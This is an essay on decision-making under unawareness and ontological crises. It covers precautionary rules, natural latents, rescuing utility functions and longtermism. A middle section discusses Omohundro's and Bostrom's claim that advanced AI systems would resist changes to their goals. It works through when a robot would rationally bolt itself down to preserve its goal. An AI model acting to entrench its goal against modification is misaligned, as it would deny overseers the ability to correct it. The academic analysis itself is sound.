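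The same reasoning can also support confidence. If a certain kind of action has gone as expected many times, a player may conclude that its outcomes are well understood. But the player has to decide which kind of action a new one is, and the theory gives little help with that. Building a dam, for example, is familiar engineering, but it also permanently destroys something that economists had only recently begun to count.

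In a companion paper, *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) apply induction to a decision about a project. The decision-maker can approve or reject the project, and can pay for a study first. She knows that the project might do modest damage, and thinks it worth the risk. She doesn't know that some projects of this sort carry a much greater hazard. The study would reveal whether hers is one of them, but not whether the damage will occur.

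The paper uses letters for the quantities, but the argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the project brings a benefit of 10 and the study costs 1. Of every 10 projects, 4 are hazardous and the rest are ordinary. Either kind has a 1 in 10 chance of causing damage, which would cost 20 for an ordinary project and 300 for a hazardous one.

| Policy | Value by her own model | Actual expected value |
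|---|---|---|
| Approve without a study | 8 | −3.2 |
| Study, then approve unless the project is hazardous | 7 | 3.8 |
| Reject without a study | 0 | 0 |

Her own model ranks the best policy below the worst. The model contains no hazard for the study to find, so the study looks like a waste of 1. In the dam example, the planner knew $p$ and could calculate the quasi-option value, but this decision-maker would calculate it as zero. Grant and Quiggin point out that, by the agent's own model, a cautious rule can never do better than maximizing expected utility and may do worse. Only the agent's record of past surprises can justify such a rule. Grant and Quiggin call a rule "ecologically rational" if it would do better in the full situation, as judged by someone aware of everything.

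They propose two rules. The strong version of their precautionary principle applies when some option is safe from surprises, and it excludes every strategy that past experience suggests is open to unfavourable surprises. Here it leads the decision-maker to reject the project, which is better than approving it blindly. But the rule is plainly too cautious, because it also forbids the study that would tell her more. It does so because a study that uncovers a hazard leaves her 1 worse off than if she had rejected the project at the start.

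The modified version allows a strategy that is open to bad surprises if it includes a fallback, meaning a way to back out at a limited cost that is smaller than the gain she expects if nothing goes wrong. The study qualifies, since backing out costs 1 and the expected gain is 7. If $\pi$ is the probability of a bad surprise, the policy is worth

$$7(1-\pi)-\pi,$$

which is positive until $\pi$ reaches 7/8. Grant and Quiggin prove the more general result that the modified rule beats the strong one whenever a bad surprise is less likely than not. The extra step that would have tested the corridor robot's map was a cheap fallback of this kind.

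The rule also affects who pays for the study. A developer has no reason to pay for one if the regulator normally approves projects, since the study costs money and can only turn up grounds for rejection. If the regulator rejects projects without one, the developer may well find it worthwhile. The Supreme Court's decision on Hells Canyon had a similar effect, because the Commission could not license a dam until it had examined the case for building none.

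### Is any option safe from surprises?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that a strong precautionary principle is paralyzing because it forbids every option, including inaction, which carries its own risks. Grant and Quiggin can answer that their rule applies only where one option is safe from surprises. In their model, that option is rejecting the project, which always yields zero.

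That answer is less convincing if the surprise might be a new ontology, which can change the value of leaving things alone. Suppose the planner rejects the dam and later comes to think that the suffering of wild animals matters. The untouched canyon was then never worth zero, and its value may have been well below zero. The planner can still act on the discovery, but too late to help the animals that have already died. An agent can realistically look for an option that it can later abandon with tolerable losses, which is a weaker requirement than finding an option with no surprises.

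Sometimes the safest option is to change course. In *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle*, Quiggin (2013) argues that the safest climate policy is to stabilize greenhouse gases, because nobody knows what continued emissions might set off. By contrast, he estimates that deep cuts would cost around 3 per cent of GDP, about one year's growth, and thinks large surprises in that cost are unlikely. If the climate turns out to be less sensitive than people feared, the unburned fuel will still be in the ground. If it turns out to be more sensitive, a world that had stabilized carbon dioxide at 450 parts per million could still use emergency measures, which might bring the effective concentration down to about 350, though at a high price and with possible side effects. These measures become steadily less adequate at higher concentrations.

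The dam example lost this asymmetry when we supposed that an early dam might save a town. Quiggin's case depends on the judgement that cutting emissions holds few surprises. Someone who thought that slower growth might leave poor countries permanently worse off would dispute that judgement, which is the right thing to disagree about.

Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, set out axioms for an agent that takes surprises into account. They add two unforeseen outcomes to the known ones, one ranked below the worst and the other above the best. The agent ranks every act that might lead to the unforeseen bad outcome below every act that cannot, however attractive the first is otherwise. It does this without estimating how likely a surprise is.

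This justifies the precautionary rules, but it has a serious drawback. An agent with these preferences would accept the certainty of the worst outcome it can foresee to avoid an act that might have an unforeseen bad result. Its choices then depend almost entirely on which acts it puts in that category. Grant and Quiggin do limit the rules to what they call domains of unfavourable surprises, such as poorly understood threats to health or the environment. Their example of the opposite is scientific research, since its purpose is to discover things nobody expected.

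It isn't obvious which domain a change of ontology belongs to. A society may cut down a grove and later come to value it, or it may protect a grove for the sake of a god and later stop believing in the god. The second society has lost some timber but can still fell the trees, whereas the first can't bring an ancient grove back. This difference is the best inductive case for caution about permanent changes to things people do not yet know how to value. It doesn't justify every delay, because a patient who dies while doctors wait for a better theory of disease has also suffered something irreversible.

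### When nobody can tell which way the surprises point

Some philosophers of altruism doubt that the argument can get this far. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He argues that they cannot conceive of many futures that matter, and that their intuitions do not account for those futures precisely enough. He therefore replaces expected value with a version that includes this unawareness, and concludes that they cannot use it to compare their strategies.

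We can treat the value of a strategy as a range instead of a number. In the dam example, waiting was better than building now by 1. Suppose the possibilities that nobody has thought of could shift this difference by anything from −5 to 5, and there is no good reason to pick a point in between. The difference then runs from −4 to 6, and the planner can't say that either choice is better. If the two choices were tied, a bonus of 1 for waiting would make waiting better, but here it only moves the range to between −3 and 7, which still includes both negative and positive values.

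The natural assumption that unknown considerations cancel out requires them to balance exactly, which is a very precise claim about something nobody knows. The balance ends once someone discovers a consideration that favours one side, and the planner had no particular reason to expect it to last even that long. Waiting to learn more doesn't avoid the problem, because waiting has unforeseen effects too. Money set aside for wiser people to spend doesn't go to something urgent, and others may follow the example.

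The objection is serious for very large decisions but weaker for a canyon. *Cluelessness*, a restatement of the argument, limits the conclusion to impartial altruism and does not claim that nothing people do matters. Someone who cares about a particular river and the people near it knows a fair amount about how dams work and what has gone wrong with them before. In that case, the unknown possibilities may change the comparison only slightly.

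Other replies challenge the argument itself. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that nobody has shown where the line falls between problems we understand well enough to trust our best guess and problems where we should suspend judgment. This counts against extreme versions of the view, but there can be clear cases on both sides of a blurred line. *A case for ignoring unawareness* argues that people can have reasons to prefer one action even when their probabilities are imprecise, and recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments. "Keep your options open" is a simple argument, but simple arguments can leave out considerations such as the early dam and the flooded town.

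*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats an unaware agent as one that has not finished thinking. If such an agent is rational, it cannot predict which way further thought will move its estimates, so ordinary precise probabilities suit it quite well. This is plausible for consequences that the agent could derive from what it already knows. It is less plausible for a new physics, because the coin robot could not have got from household objects to quantum fields without new observations, however long it thought.

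A better reply may be to look for cases that need no probabilities. Kreps's first condition was that a longer menu is never worse. If a planner who waits can still do everything that a planner who acts now can do, then whatever anyone discovers, the only possible loss from waiting is the delay. In terms of ranges, the unknown possibilities might then add anything from 0 to 5 to the case for waiting, and the verdict is clear. Few real choices fully meet this condition, because waiting usually closes off something. But a planner can check how nearly a choice meets it by listing what each course of action would make impossible, which doesn't require imagining the future in detail. The list will have gaps, because it uses the vocabulary of the current ontology, and the planner must also trust whoever makes the later choice.

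### When an agent would rather fix its goal

An agent that wants to protect its goal may lack that trust. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that most sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to keep their utility functions from changing. In his example, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The agent has a strong reason to prevent this, because the result would be disastrous by its present goal. Nick Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity, and argued that agents with almost any final goal would have reason to pursue it. If they are right, an agent that expects to reinterpret its values may want to act irreversibly before it does.

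The corridor robot shows where this reasoning fails. Suppose it is in old cell 3, ready to bolt itself down, and worries that a later self will reinterpret the goal and walk away. If the corridor has four cells, there is nothing to reinterpret, and a later self with the same goal will stay where it is. If the corridor has five cells, the old goal does not rank the two candidate cells, so the bolts would not protect anything the goal specified. The prospect of reinterpretation gives the robot no reason to bolt itself down in either case.

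The robot may still have reason to fear that its goal will drift for some unrelated reason. Suppose the corridor has a 1 in 10 chance of being longer than it looks. If the robot bolts itself to the middle cell of a longer corridor, it scores about a half by the translated utility function, so bolting lowers its score by 0.05 on average. A robot that stays mobile avoids this loss but scores nothing if it abandons the goal. Bolting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of abandoning the goal is above 1 in 20. A chance that high is plausible, and an agent with good evidence that an arsonist was about to take control of it should probably act without waiting for a better understanding of physics.

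An agent that has never considered that its model might be wrong will not make this comparison. In that model the bolts have no downside, so even a tiny risk of drift justifies them. Goal preservation is therefore most likely to cause irreversible mistakes in an agent that has not taken Grant and Quiggin's inductive step.

After a change of ontology, most goals are still clear in some cases but undefined in others. The diamond-maximizer's goal still covers ordinary diamond, and leaves open only whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The agent could safely commit to counting ordinary diamond while that question stays open. But turning everything within reach into ordinary diamond would be unsafe, because it would use up the material needed to make carbon-14 diamond and so settle the question by accident.

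An agent needs a way to distinguish a later self that understands its values better from one that has replaced them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a condition that helps. They study agents that pause to refine their values, for example by dividing a vaguely described act into more specific ones. In their illustration, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Refinement is useful because an agent that has divided an act into several versions can choose the best one instead of having to accept their average.

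Suppose a planner values "build a dam" at 8 and has no better option. There are two possible sites, and the planner expects reflection to show that one is worth 11 and the other 5, but doesn't yet know which is which. The average is 8, but after reflecting the planner can choose the site worth 11, so reflection is worth 3. London and Mohseni prove that under their assumptions the expected gain from reflection is always positive, although they don't subtract anything for delay.

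The most important assumption is that the value an agent now assigns to an act equals the average value it expects to assign to that act after reflection. An agent that satisfies this assumption may change its mind, but it doesn't expect to change it in any particular direction. Omohundro's book lover violates the assumption because it can predict that its altered self will value burning books more. The planner choosing between two sites satisfies it, so the planner has no reason to resist its later judgment.

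The theorem also requires the agent to assign probabilities to how its reflection might turn out. London and Mohseni allow for acts that nobody has thought of by adding a catch-all option, but the agent still needs some expectation about what the catch-all contains. DiGiovanni would deny that the agent has such an expectation. Since every act in London and Mohseni's framework starts with a definite value, the result applies more naturally to a vague goal than to a goal that no longer refers to anything.

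An agent can often judge in advance whether a change will be a refinement by looking at what would cause it. Learning about neutrons gives the diamond-maximizer a question about its goal that it would have wanted to answer anyway, while an arsonist with access to its code does not. The agent can also protect itself without making anything permanent. If the robot had kept a note that it wanted cell 3 because of the power socket, its later self, with a better map, would have known which cell to stand in and would not have needed the bolts.

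## Temperature after atomic physics: goals that survive a new theory

In the late eighteenth century, many chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things into cold ones. Physicists later explained heat as the disordered motion of particles instead. This was a large change of ontology, but nobody who wanted a warm bedroom had to reconsider what they wanted. The corridor robot's goal of standing in cell 3, by contrast, became ambiguous after the discovery of just one extra cell. If most goals are like wanting a warm bedroom, ontological crises are rarely a reason to delay irreversible optimization.

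In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant suggest that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. To a physicist, such things may be less real than atoms and quarks. But human values aren't defined in terms of quarks, so people can keep their values even when their understanding of quarks changes completely. In a footnote, they add that they would also like to know what happens to values when the high level changes, which their explanation doesn't cover.

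### Rescuing warmth

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers a rule for changes in the low-level description of the world. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm and not only to feel warm to them, just as most people want their friends to be happy and not only to look happy. When they learn that heat is particle motion, they could despair, concluding that heat doesn't exist and their nerves have been fooling them. Yudkowsky recommends that they conclude instead that heat was particle motion all along, and that a hot bath is as hot as it ever was. His rule is that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that something else in the same way.

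This is advice about what to value, and consistency doesn't require anyone to take it. An agent that deleted its concern for warmth would be coherent, as would one that valued particle motion, and neither could argue the other out of its position. Yudkowsky therefore tells people who are still confused that it isn't very sensible to become an agent that values nothing. Most people will agree, but an agent keeps its old values under the new physics only because it chooses to.

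Some goals are harder to rescue. People who had always counted both chilli peppers and fireplaces as warm would learn from the new physics that only the fireplace is hot in the sense of particle motion. They could value two kinds of warmth, or decide that they had never cared about the peppers in the same way. Someone with an explicit theory that caloric was the valuable thing might look for whatever most resembles caloric, perhaps electricity. It would be better to start again from the liking for warmth that came before the theory.

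Going back to the intuition behind a theory is less attractive when the theory didn't depend on a mistake. Yudkowsky describes a believer in private property who realizes that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the publicly owned air. She could give up on ownership, or rebuild her views from the feeling that effort deserves reward. But she can also say that she owns a changing collection of atoms, which hardly changes the theory. Yudkowsky does not settle how much change to a theory is too much.

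### Needs that outlast concepts

Kaj Sotala is optimistic for a different reason. He thinks people form concepts as tools for meeting basic needs, such as feeling loved, safe or competent. For example, the concept "money within reach" is useful to someone with a pile of money fifty steps away in any direction, but they have little use for a concept that distinguishes money on the Moon from money at Alpha Centauri. On this view, people come to value a concept because it groups together situations that have led to rewards. If a new ontology breaks the concept, people still have the needs and can use them to build a replacement.

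Sotala takes a historical example from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, up to an indefinite height. Nobody had to say how high until there were aeroplanes, at which point a flight across the country became a very long series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. People had been thinking about land in two dimensions and now had to add a third. Sotala guesses that they did so by asking what ownership was for, since a plane at a great height does the landowner no harm. (The farmers in the 1946 case still had a right to compensation, because military planes had flown low enough to ruin their chicken business.)

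A reader asked Sotala how people can tell which new concepts serve their values while those values are undefined. He replied that the real core values are feelings, and that most crises don't change how the brain produces those feelings. This answer conflicts with Yudkowsky's picture, in which people want the world itself to be warm. If people only want to feel loved, a good enough illusion would satisfy them, much as a picture over the camera would satisfy a robot that wants the "right end" signal. Sotala suspects that the brain guards against this by keeping the relevant systems apart from the rest of its knowledge, so that people can't easily talk themselves into feeling loved, but this wouldn't protect them against a skilled impostor.

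Regenerated values may also differ from the old ones. Sotala notes that a child who is praised for sharing toys eventually wants to share even without praise. If she later rebuilt all her values from her basic needs, she might not become generous again.

The aeroplane crisis was harmless partly because Congress could change the law. If an earlier Congress had irrevocably granted landowners the sky above their land, the needs that ownership served would have survived the invention of the aeroplane, but nobody could have acted on them without buying thousands of permissions. So even if Sotala is right that needs outlast concepts, people have a reason not to make the concepts permanent.

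### When two models must share a concept

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when an agent can be certain in advance that a concept will carry over from one model to another. It might not, because two models can make identical predictions about everything observable and still have quite different internal parts, a point they credit to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In practice, concepts usually do carry over. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it.

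They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of the air at the two ends of a room. Each model explains the observations with a latent, a variable in the model that nobody observes directly. We can also think of Bob as Alice after she has adopted a better theory.

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observations:

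$$P_A(x_1,x_2)=P_B(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{for all } x_1,x_2.$$

Each agent's latent $\Lambda$ must also explain everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation:

$$P(x_1,x_2\mid\lambda)=P(x_1\mid\lambda)\,P(x_2\mid\lambda).$$

Once Alice knows the value of her latent, looking at one end of the room tells her nothing more about the other end.

A latent is redundant if either observation is enough to determine it, so that

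$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. A natural latent is one that both mediates and is redundant.

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose $\Lambda$ mediates and $\Lambda'$ is redundant. Once $\Lambda$ is fixed, the two observations are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it doesn't vary while $\Lambda$ is fixed. Therefore $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

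A natural latent is redundant, so if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers must be a function of his. She doesn't need to know anything else about Bob's model. This is useful to an agent worried about a future ontology, because it usually can't describe that ontology yet.

Only a natural latent can give Alice a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might choose. Bob could use the complete state of one end of the room, $X_1$, as his latent. This mediates because anyone who already knows $X_1$ learns nothing more about $X_2$ from looking at $X_1$ again. He could also use $X_2$. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant. It mediates by assumption, so it is a natural latent.

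Alice needs mediation only if she wants her latent to explain the whole connection between the observations. A goal doesn't have to explain anything, so redundancy is enough to guarantee that it translates into any new model whose latent mediates. The air in the room gives examples of each combination:

| Variable | Can either end alone determine it? | Does it make the ends independent? | Is translation guaranteed? |
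|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the air is above freezing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact state of the left end | No | Yes | No |

These answers are approximate, but very accurate for air at thermal equilibrium. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air contains about $2.5\times10^{16}$ molecules. The energy of their motion gives the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree, and any other cubic millimetre gives practically the same value. Chaotic collisions destroy nearly all other correlations between distant parts of the room, so those parts are nearly independent once the temperature is known. Any later theory that fully explains why the two ends of the room resemble each other must therefore contain something that determines the temperature, whether or not it includes molecules.

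Natural latents can also connect an earlier time with a later one. Some systems quickly lose most of the information about their starting state but conserve part of it, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the conserved part to be an approximate natural latent between the two times. For example, a sealed, insulated box of gas soon loses all information about where each molecule started, but its total energy stays the same.

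### A coin in two batches

Exact redundancy is rare, but Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem tolerates small errors. In their numerical example, Carol has a coin and thinks that every bias, from always tails to always heads, is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, because nothing else connects them. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually give the same one. They differ a little under 2 per cent of the time, mostly when the coin is close to fair.

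Wentworth and Lorell measure errors by entropy, the average amount of uncertainty in bits. Before any flips Carol has one full bit of uncertainty about the first median. After seeing only the second batch she has 0.058 bits. If $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the error in mediation and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ the error in redundancy, the approximate version of the theorem is

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

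Here the bound is $0+2\times0.058$, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median perfectly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty remaining once Carol knows the bias is about 0.04 bits.

A small average error can still matter a lot to an agent that can't undo its choice. Suppose Carol makes a permanent commitment based on the first median. She gains 1 if the second batch agrees and loses 100 if it doesn't. The chance of disagreement is under 2 per cent, but she still loses about 0.8 on average. She should commit at once if the first batch has 700 heads, since the second is then almost certain to agree, but keep flipping if it has 503. The theorem limits how much information is lost in translation on average, but it doesn't limit how much an agent can lose when the translation fails.

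### Translating one list of features into another

A guarantee that covers every possible successor ontology is hard to give, but an agent that already has both the old ontology and the new one can check whether one translates into the other. Lang and Forré (2025) define one kind of translation in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, which aims to learn what people value from their feedback on AI systems whose behaviour those people only partly understand.

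In their framework, an ontology is a function $\lambda$ that gives each possible history $\xi$ a list of feature strengths. A person's values give each feature $\omega$ a weight $R(\omega)$, and the value of a history is the weighted sum

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R(\omega).$$

One of their examples is a child who likes stories that jump around in time, with a weight of 2, and dislikes moral lessons, with a weight of −1. A story with a strength of 3 on the first feature, 2 on the second and 0 on any others she cares about is worth (2 × 3) + (−1 × 2) = 4 to her.

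If $\hat\lambda$ is another ontology for the same histories, a linear ontology translation from $\hat\lambda$ to $\lambda$ is a linear map $\Psi$ such that

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi))=\lambda(\xi)\quad\text{for every possible history }\xi.$$

Such a translation exists when every old feature is a weighted sum of the new features, with the same weights in every possible history. Suppose a critic replaces "jumps around in time" with separate scores for flashbacks and for chapters out of order, and the old score was always the sum of the two. Both new features then get the child's old weight of 2, and she ranks every story as before.

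Lang and Forré call a translation belief-compatible if the map that converts the true features also converts the features the person believes are present. These beliefs can be wrong. In an earlier experiment they describe, people watching a simulated robot hand sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A translation that converted only the true features would give a wrong interpretation of those people's approval.

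Temperature can fail this test even though it is a natural latent. Suppose a new ontology describes a gas by its total kinetic energy and its number of molecules. Two litres of air have twice as much of both as one litre at the same temperature and pressure, so a linear map would have to give the two litres twice the temperature. Adding average energy per molecule as a third feature solves the problem. A failed linear translation may therefore show only that the new ontology is missing a feature, so it is weak evidence that a goal has lost its meaning.

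### Where the guarantee stops

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the two models to make the same predictions about the chosen observations. But scientists usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something different. In the corridor robot example, let $X_1$ be the number of steps from the robot to the left end, and $X_2$ the number to the right end. In a model with four cells, these always add up to 3, so either number gives the robot's position. Position is then an exact natural latent, and "cell 3" is a function of it. In a model with five cells, the numbers add up to 4, so the two models disagree about the observations and the theorem doesn't apply.

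Wentworth and Lorell accordingly limit their claim about science to parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. At everyday speeds, Newton's predictions are practically the same as Einstein's, so a shipping company can keep charging by mass without choosing between proper mass and relativistic mass, but the mass-maximizer has to choose once it can accelerate matter to near the speed of light.

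Models that nearly agree can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a cable carries a random message of a million bits. If the cable works, the output equals the input, and the message is a natural latent between them. If it is broken, the output is unrelated noise, and there is nothing for a latent to explain. One agent is nearly certain that the cable works, and the other is nearly certain that it is broken. Each gives the opposite possibility a probability of $2^{-50}$, about one in a quadrillion.

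The agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, Kullback-Leibler divergence, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. The agent that thinks the cable is broken could compare the first 50 bits at each end. If they all matched, it would think the cable was as likely to work as not, and after ten more matches, about a thousand times more likely to work than not. So a very small part of the message is enough to replace one set of concepts with the other.

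Some readers of the post doubted that this was a defect. A short but decisive experiment can persuade neuroscientists to divide up the brain in a new way, and perhaps it should. Wentworth also found a partial repair that uses a different latent. The two agents still disagree about its probable value, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the message. He extended this to a general bound, which he calls mediocre and which gets worse as the number of variables grows. Whether or not the example is a defect, an agent can't conclude that its concepts will last just because it expects to need only a little more evidence.

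Two variables may also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if they share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and are otherwise unrelated. Suppose two towns each have rain on half of all days, and have the same weather three days in four. Neither town's weather determines anything about the other's with certainty, so the only quantity both determine is a constant, which can't explain why the towns tend to have rain together. Averages over many years would come closer to giving a natural latent, for the same reason that batches of 1,000 flips come closer than single flips. This helps explain why natural latents tend to be high-level quantities, as one would expect from Demski and Garrabrant's view.

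Even where natural latents exist, the theorem doesn't show that people value them. A widow may want the ring her husband gave her and refuse an exact copy, although neither half of the ring shows whether it is the original. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about a state that no single remark or expression reliably reveals. The gas is an unusually favourable example because equilibrium destroys nearly everything about it except a few quantities such as temperature. Most things people care about, including people, are far from equilibrium.

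Wentworth and Lorell offer evidence that different minds tend to use the same concepts. Neural networks appear to represent many concepts that humans recognize, and different networks often develop similar internal representations. Natural latents could explain this, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains a connection between observations, which makes it useful to a system with limited capacity. But a criticism published in 2026 attributes the similarity to shared data. The networks learn from photographs and text that people thought worth producing, almost all of it about things of roughly human size. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems or surveys of galaxies might form concepts with no human counterpart.

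The critic accepts the mathematics but disputes that variables of this kind generally exist. Even temperature can't always be the average energy of molecules, because radiation has a temperature but contains no molecules.

This criticism makes little difference to someone choosing a boiler. The people who use the house later will have similar bodies and live at the same scale, so they will probably recognize a warm room, whatever makes human concepts converge. The criticism matters more if minds with different senses and training will make the later decisions, or if the agent plans to act at scales nobody has observed.

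### When there is little reason to wait

If a goal depends only on a variable that any acceptable new theory must determine, a change of ontology can't reverse the agent's ranking of outcomes. Waiting for the new theory then has no quasi-option value. If the planner in the dam example had known that no discovery could change the value of the dam or the canyon, the only effect of waiting would have been a loss of 2. An agent may still have ordinary reasons to wait, such as a likely fall in the price of concrete.

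An agent can look for goals of this kind without knowing the future theory by measuring what it values in several independent ways and checking whether the results agree. For example, two thermometers at opposite ends of a bedroom are a good test of whether "warm bedroom" refers to something that would still be part of a new physics. But the results must agree under the conditions the agent's action will create, and the most ambitious irreversible actions create conditions nobody has seen.

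A town that wants warm houses can lay hot-water pipes meant to last a century without waiting for a final theory of matter. But an agent that wants to make the whole universe as hot as possible needs to decide first whether it cares about the motion of molecules or about temperature in general, because it would end up with a great deal of radiation, which is worthless if only molecular motion matters.

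## Saving souls: when the thing valued turns out not to exist

When people learned that heat is the motion of particles, their bedrooms were still warm. But someone who devotes a lifetime to saving souls and then learns that souls don't exist may have nothing left to work for. Whether souls exist is disputed, but the example only supposes that they don't.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine someone close to this position, an altruist in the Middle Ages who wants to benefit the far future. Bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward would have been enormously valuable, but the altruist would probably not have thought of that. He might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence.

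In Greaves and MacAskill's version, the altruist overlooks the benefits of science. They don't mention souls. If he wants future people to live well, learning about science would change his plan but not his goal, so he has no ontological crisis. He does have one if he wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and there are no souls, because then no plan is any better than another.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that people today are probably overlooking things just as important, but they think this requires no deep change in how people reason from present evidence. They give three reasons. First, everyone uses coarse models, and failing to draw a distinction, like lacking a fact, doesn't make a decision irrational at the time. Second, people can add a catch-all state to their models, "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of". Third, an unnoticed better option doesn't spoil a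 comparison between the options people have noticed. Greaves and MacAskill do allow that unawareness should affect the probabilities and values that go into the calculation.

This is a fair defence of the altruist's rationality, but it does little to make him more careful. Suppose he values only saved souls and thinks there is a one-half probability that souls don't exist. If they don't, every option saves zero souls, so that possibility doesn't affect how his options compare, and he chooses just as he would if he were certain that souls exist. Waiting also looks terrible to him, because people die unconverted every day. Like Grant and Quiggin's decision-maker, who saw no point in paying for a study, he cannot express a reason for caution in his own model.

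### Moral error as an angle

James Yamada replied to Greaves and MacAskill in *The Case for Ontological Longtermism*, posted on the EA Forum on 21 October 2025 and listed under its *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition* (2025). Yamada thinks that the medieval altruist went wrong because he was mistaken about what exists, and therefore about what matters, and that anyone who might be making a similar mistake should give high priority to finding out.

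Yamada compares the altruist to a walker with a faulty compass. Someone who walks a distance $d$ at an angle $\Theta$ to true north gets only $d\cos\Theta$ further north. In the same way, he treats the real value of an action as its expected value by present standards, scaled by how well those standards line up with the correct ones:

$$EV_{\text{true}}=EV_{\text{present}}\cos\Theta.$$

An action that seems to be worth 100 units would then turn out as follows:

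| Angle between present and correct values | Real value |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100 |
| 60° | 50 |
| 90° | 0 |
| 120° | −50 |

When the error exceeds 90 degrees, greater effort does greater harm. Yamada contrasts this kind of error with ordinary imprecision, which he pictures as a cone around the direction of travel. He thinks the discovery of germs mostly narrowed the cone, by making public health more effective, and only slightly corrected the angle, by replacing moral and religious explanations of disease.

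The formula also gives a value for discovery. If $D$ is the amount of discovery, and the expected value by present standards stays fixed, then

$$\frac{d\,EV_{\text{true}}}{dD}=-EV_{\text{present}}\sin\Theta\,\frac{d\Theta}{dD}.$$

This is positive if discovery reduces the angle. Yamada says the gain is larger when the misalignment is wide, which is true up to 90 degrees. For an action that seems worth 100, correcting the angle by one degree adds about 0.3 at 10 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and 1.7 at 90. It adds only 0.9 at 150 degrees and almost nothing at 180.

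He also warns that small errors compound over long periods, but his formula doesn't support this. A 5-degree error reduces the value by 0.4 per cent, however far the walker goes. A civilization with a longer reach would lose more in total, but it would also achieve more.

Using a single angle for a whole outlook causes a more serious problem, because the formula then multiplies the value of every action by the same number. As long as that number is positive, the ranking stays the same, so the model gives no reason to prefer one ordinary action to another. In practice, the angle must differ between actions. Most people today would still approve of a medieval Christian who fed the poor to save his own soul, but not of one who converted people at swordpoint, though both acted on the same false belief. The altruist needed to know which of his actions depended on that belief.

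The model also assumes that there is a correct direction. A believer in objective moral truth can accept this, and so can someone who defines the correct values as the ones people would reach after ideal reflection. But the model doesn't fit an agent whose values have become undefined. Once the coin robot had its new physics, it had no direction, so there was no angle to measure between it and the correct direction.

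Even if a correct direction exists, nobody has an estimate of the angle. Yamada admits that he can't give reasonable bounds and recommends assuming that it is large. His evidence is a list of past and possible future discoveries, some of which affect people's plans more than their values. For example, the 1998 discovery that the expansion of the universe is accelerating affects which galaxies anyone could reach, but not obviously what would be worth doing there.

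Yamada suggests that value probably has many dimensions rather than two, in which case a direction chosen at random would be nearly at right angles to the correct one. With 100 dimensions, the cosine would average zero and typically be about 0.1 in size, so an action that seemed worth 100 would typically be worth about 10 or −10. Most ambitious projects would then be pointless on average, and so would research, unless it reliably turned people in the right direction.

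A commenter on the essay doubted that discovery would lead to progress. A discovery might reveal what really matters, but it might also wrongly convince people that they had found it and lead them to do something disastrous. Yamada conceded that this rules out any strong argument that discovery is good overall. He still favours it because "it's still the only process that has ever changed what we're unaware of". That is a good reason to think discovery is necessary for progress, but it doesn't show that progress is likely to follow.

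### A fund for saving souls

The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Greaves and MacAskill also recommend research into better ways of helping the far future, and Yamada thinks large priorities such as preventing human extinction probably still hold despite his argument. They disagree more about what to protect from change.

Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could save money in a fund that pays out when a good enough opportunity appears. Later governments might misuse the money, but Greaves and MacAskill calculate that even a 90 per cent chance of misuse over a century is only about 2 per cent a year, which investment returns could plausibly outweigh. They add that writing the fund's mission into the society's constitution could reduce this risk.

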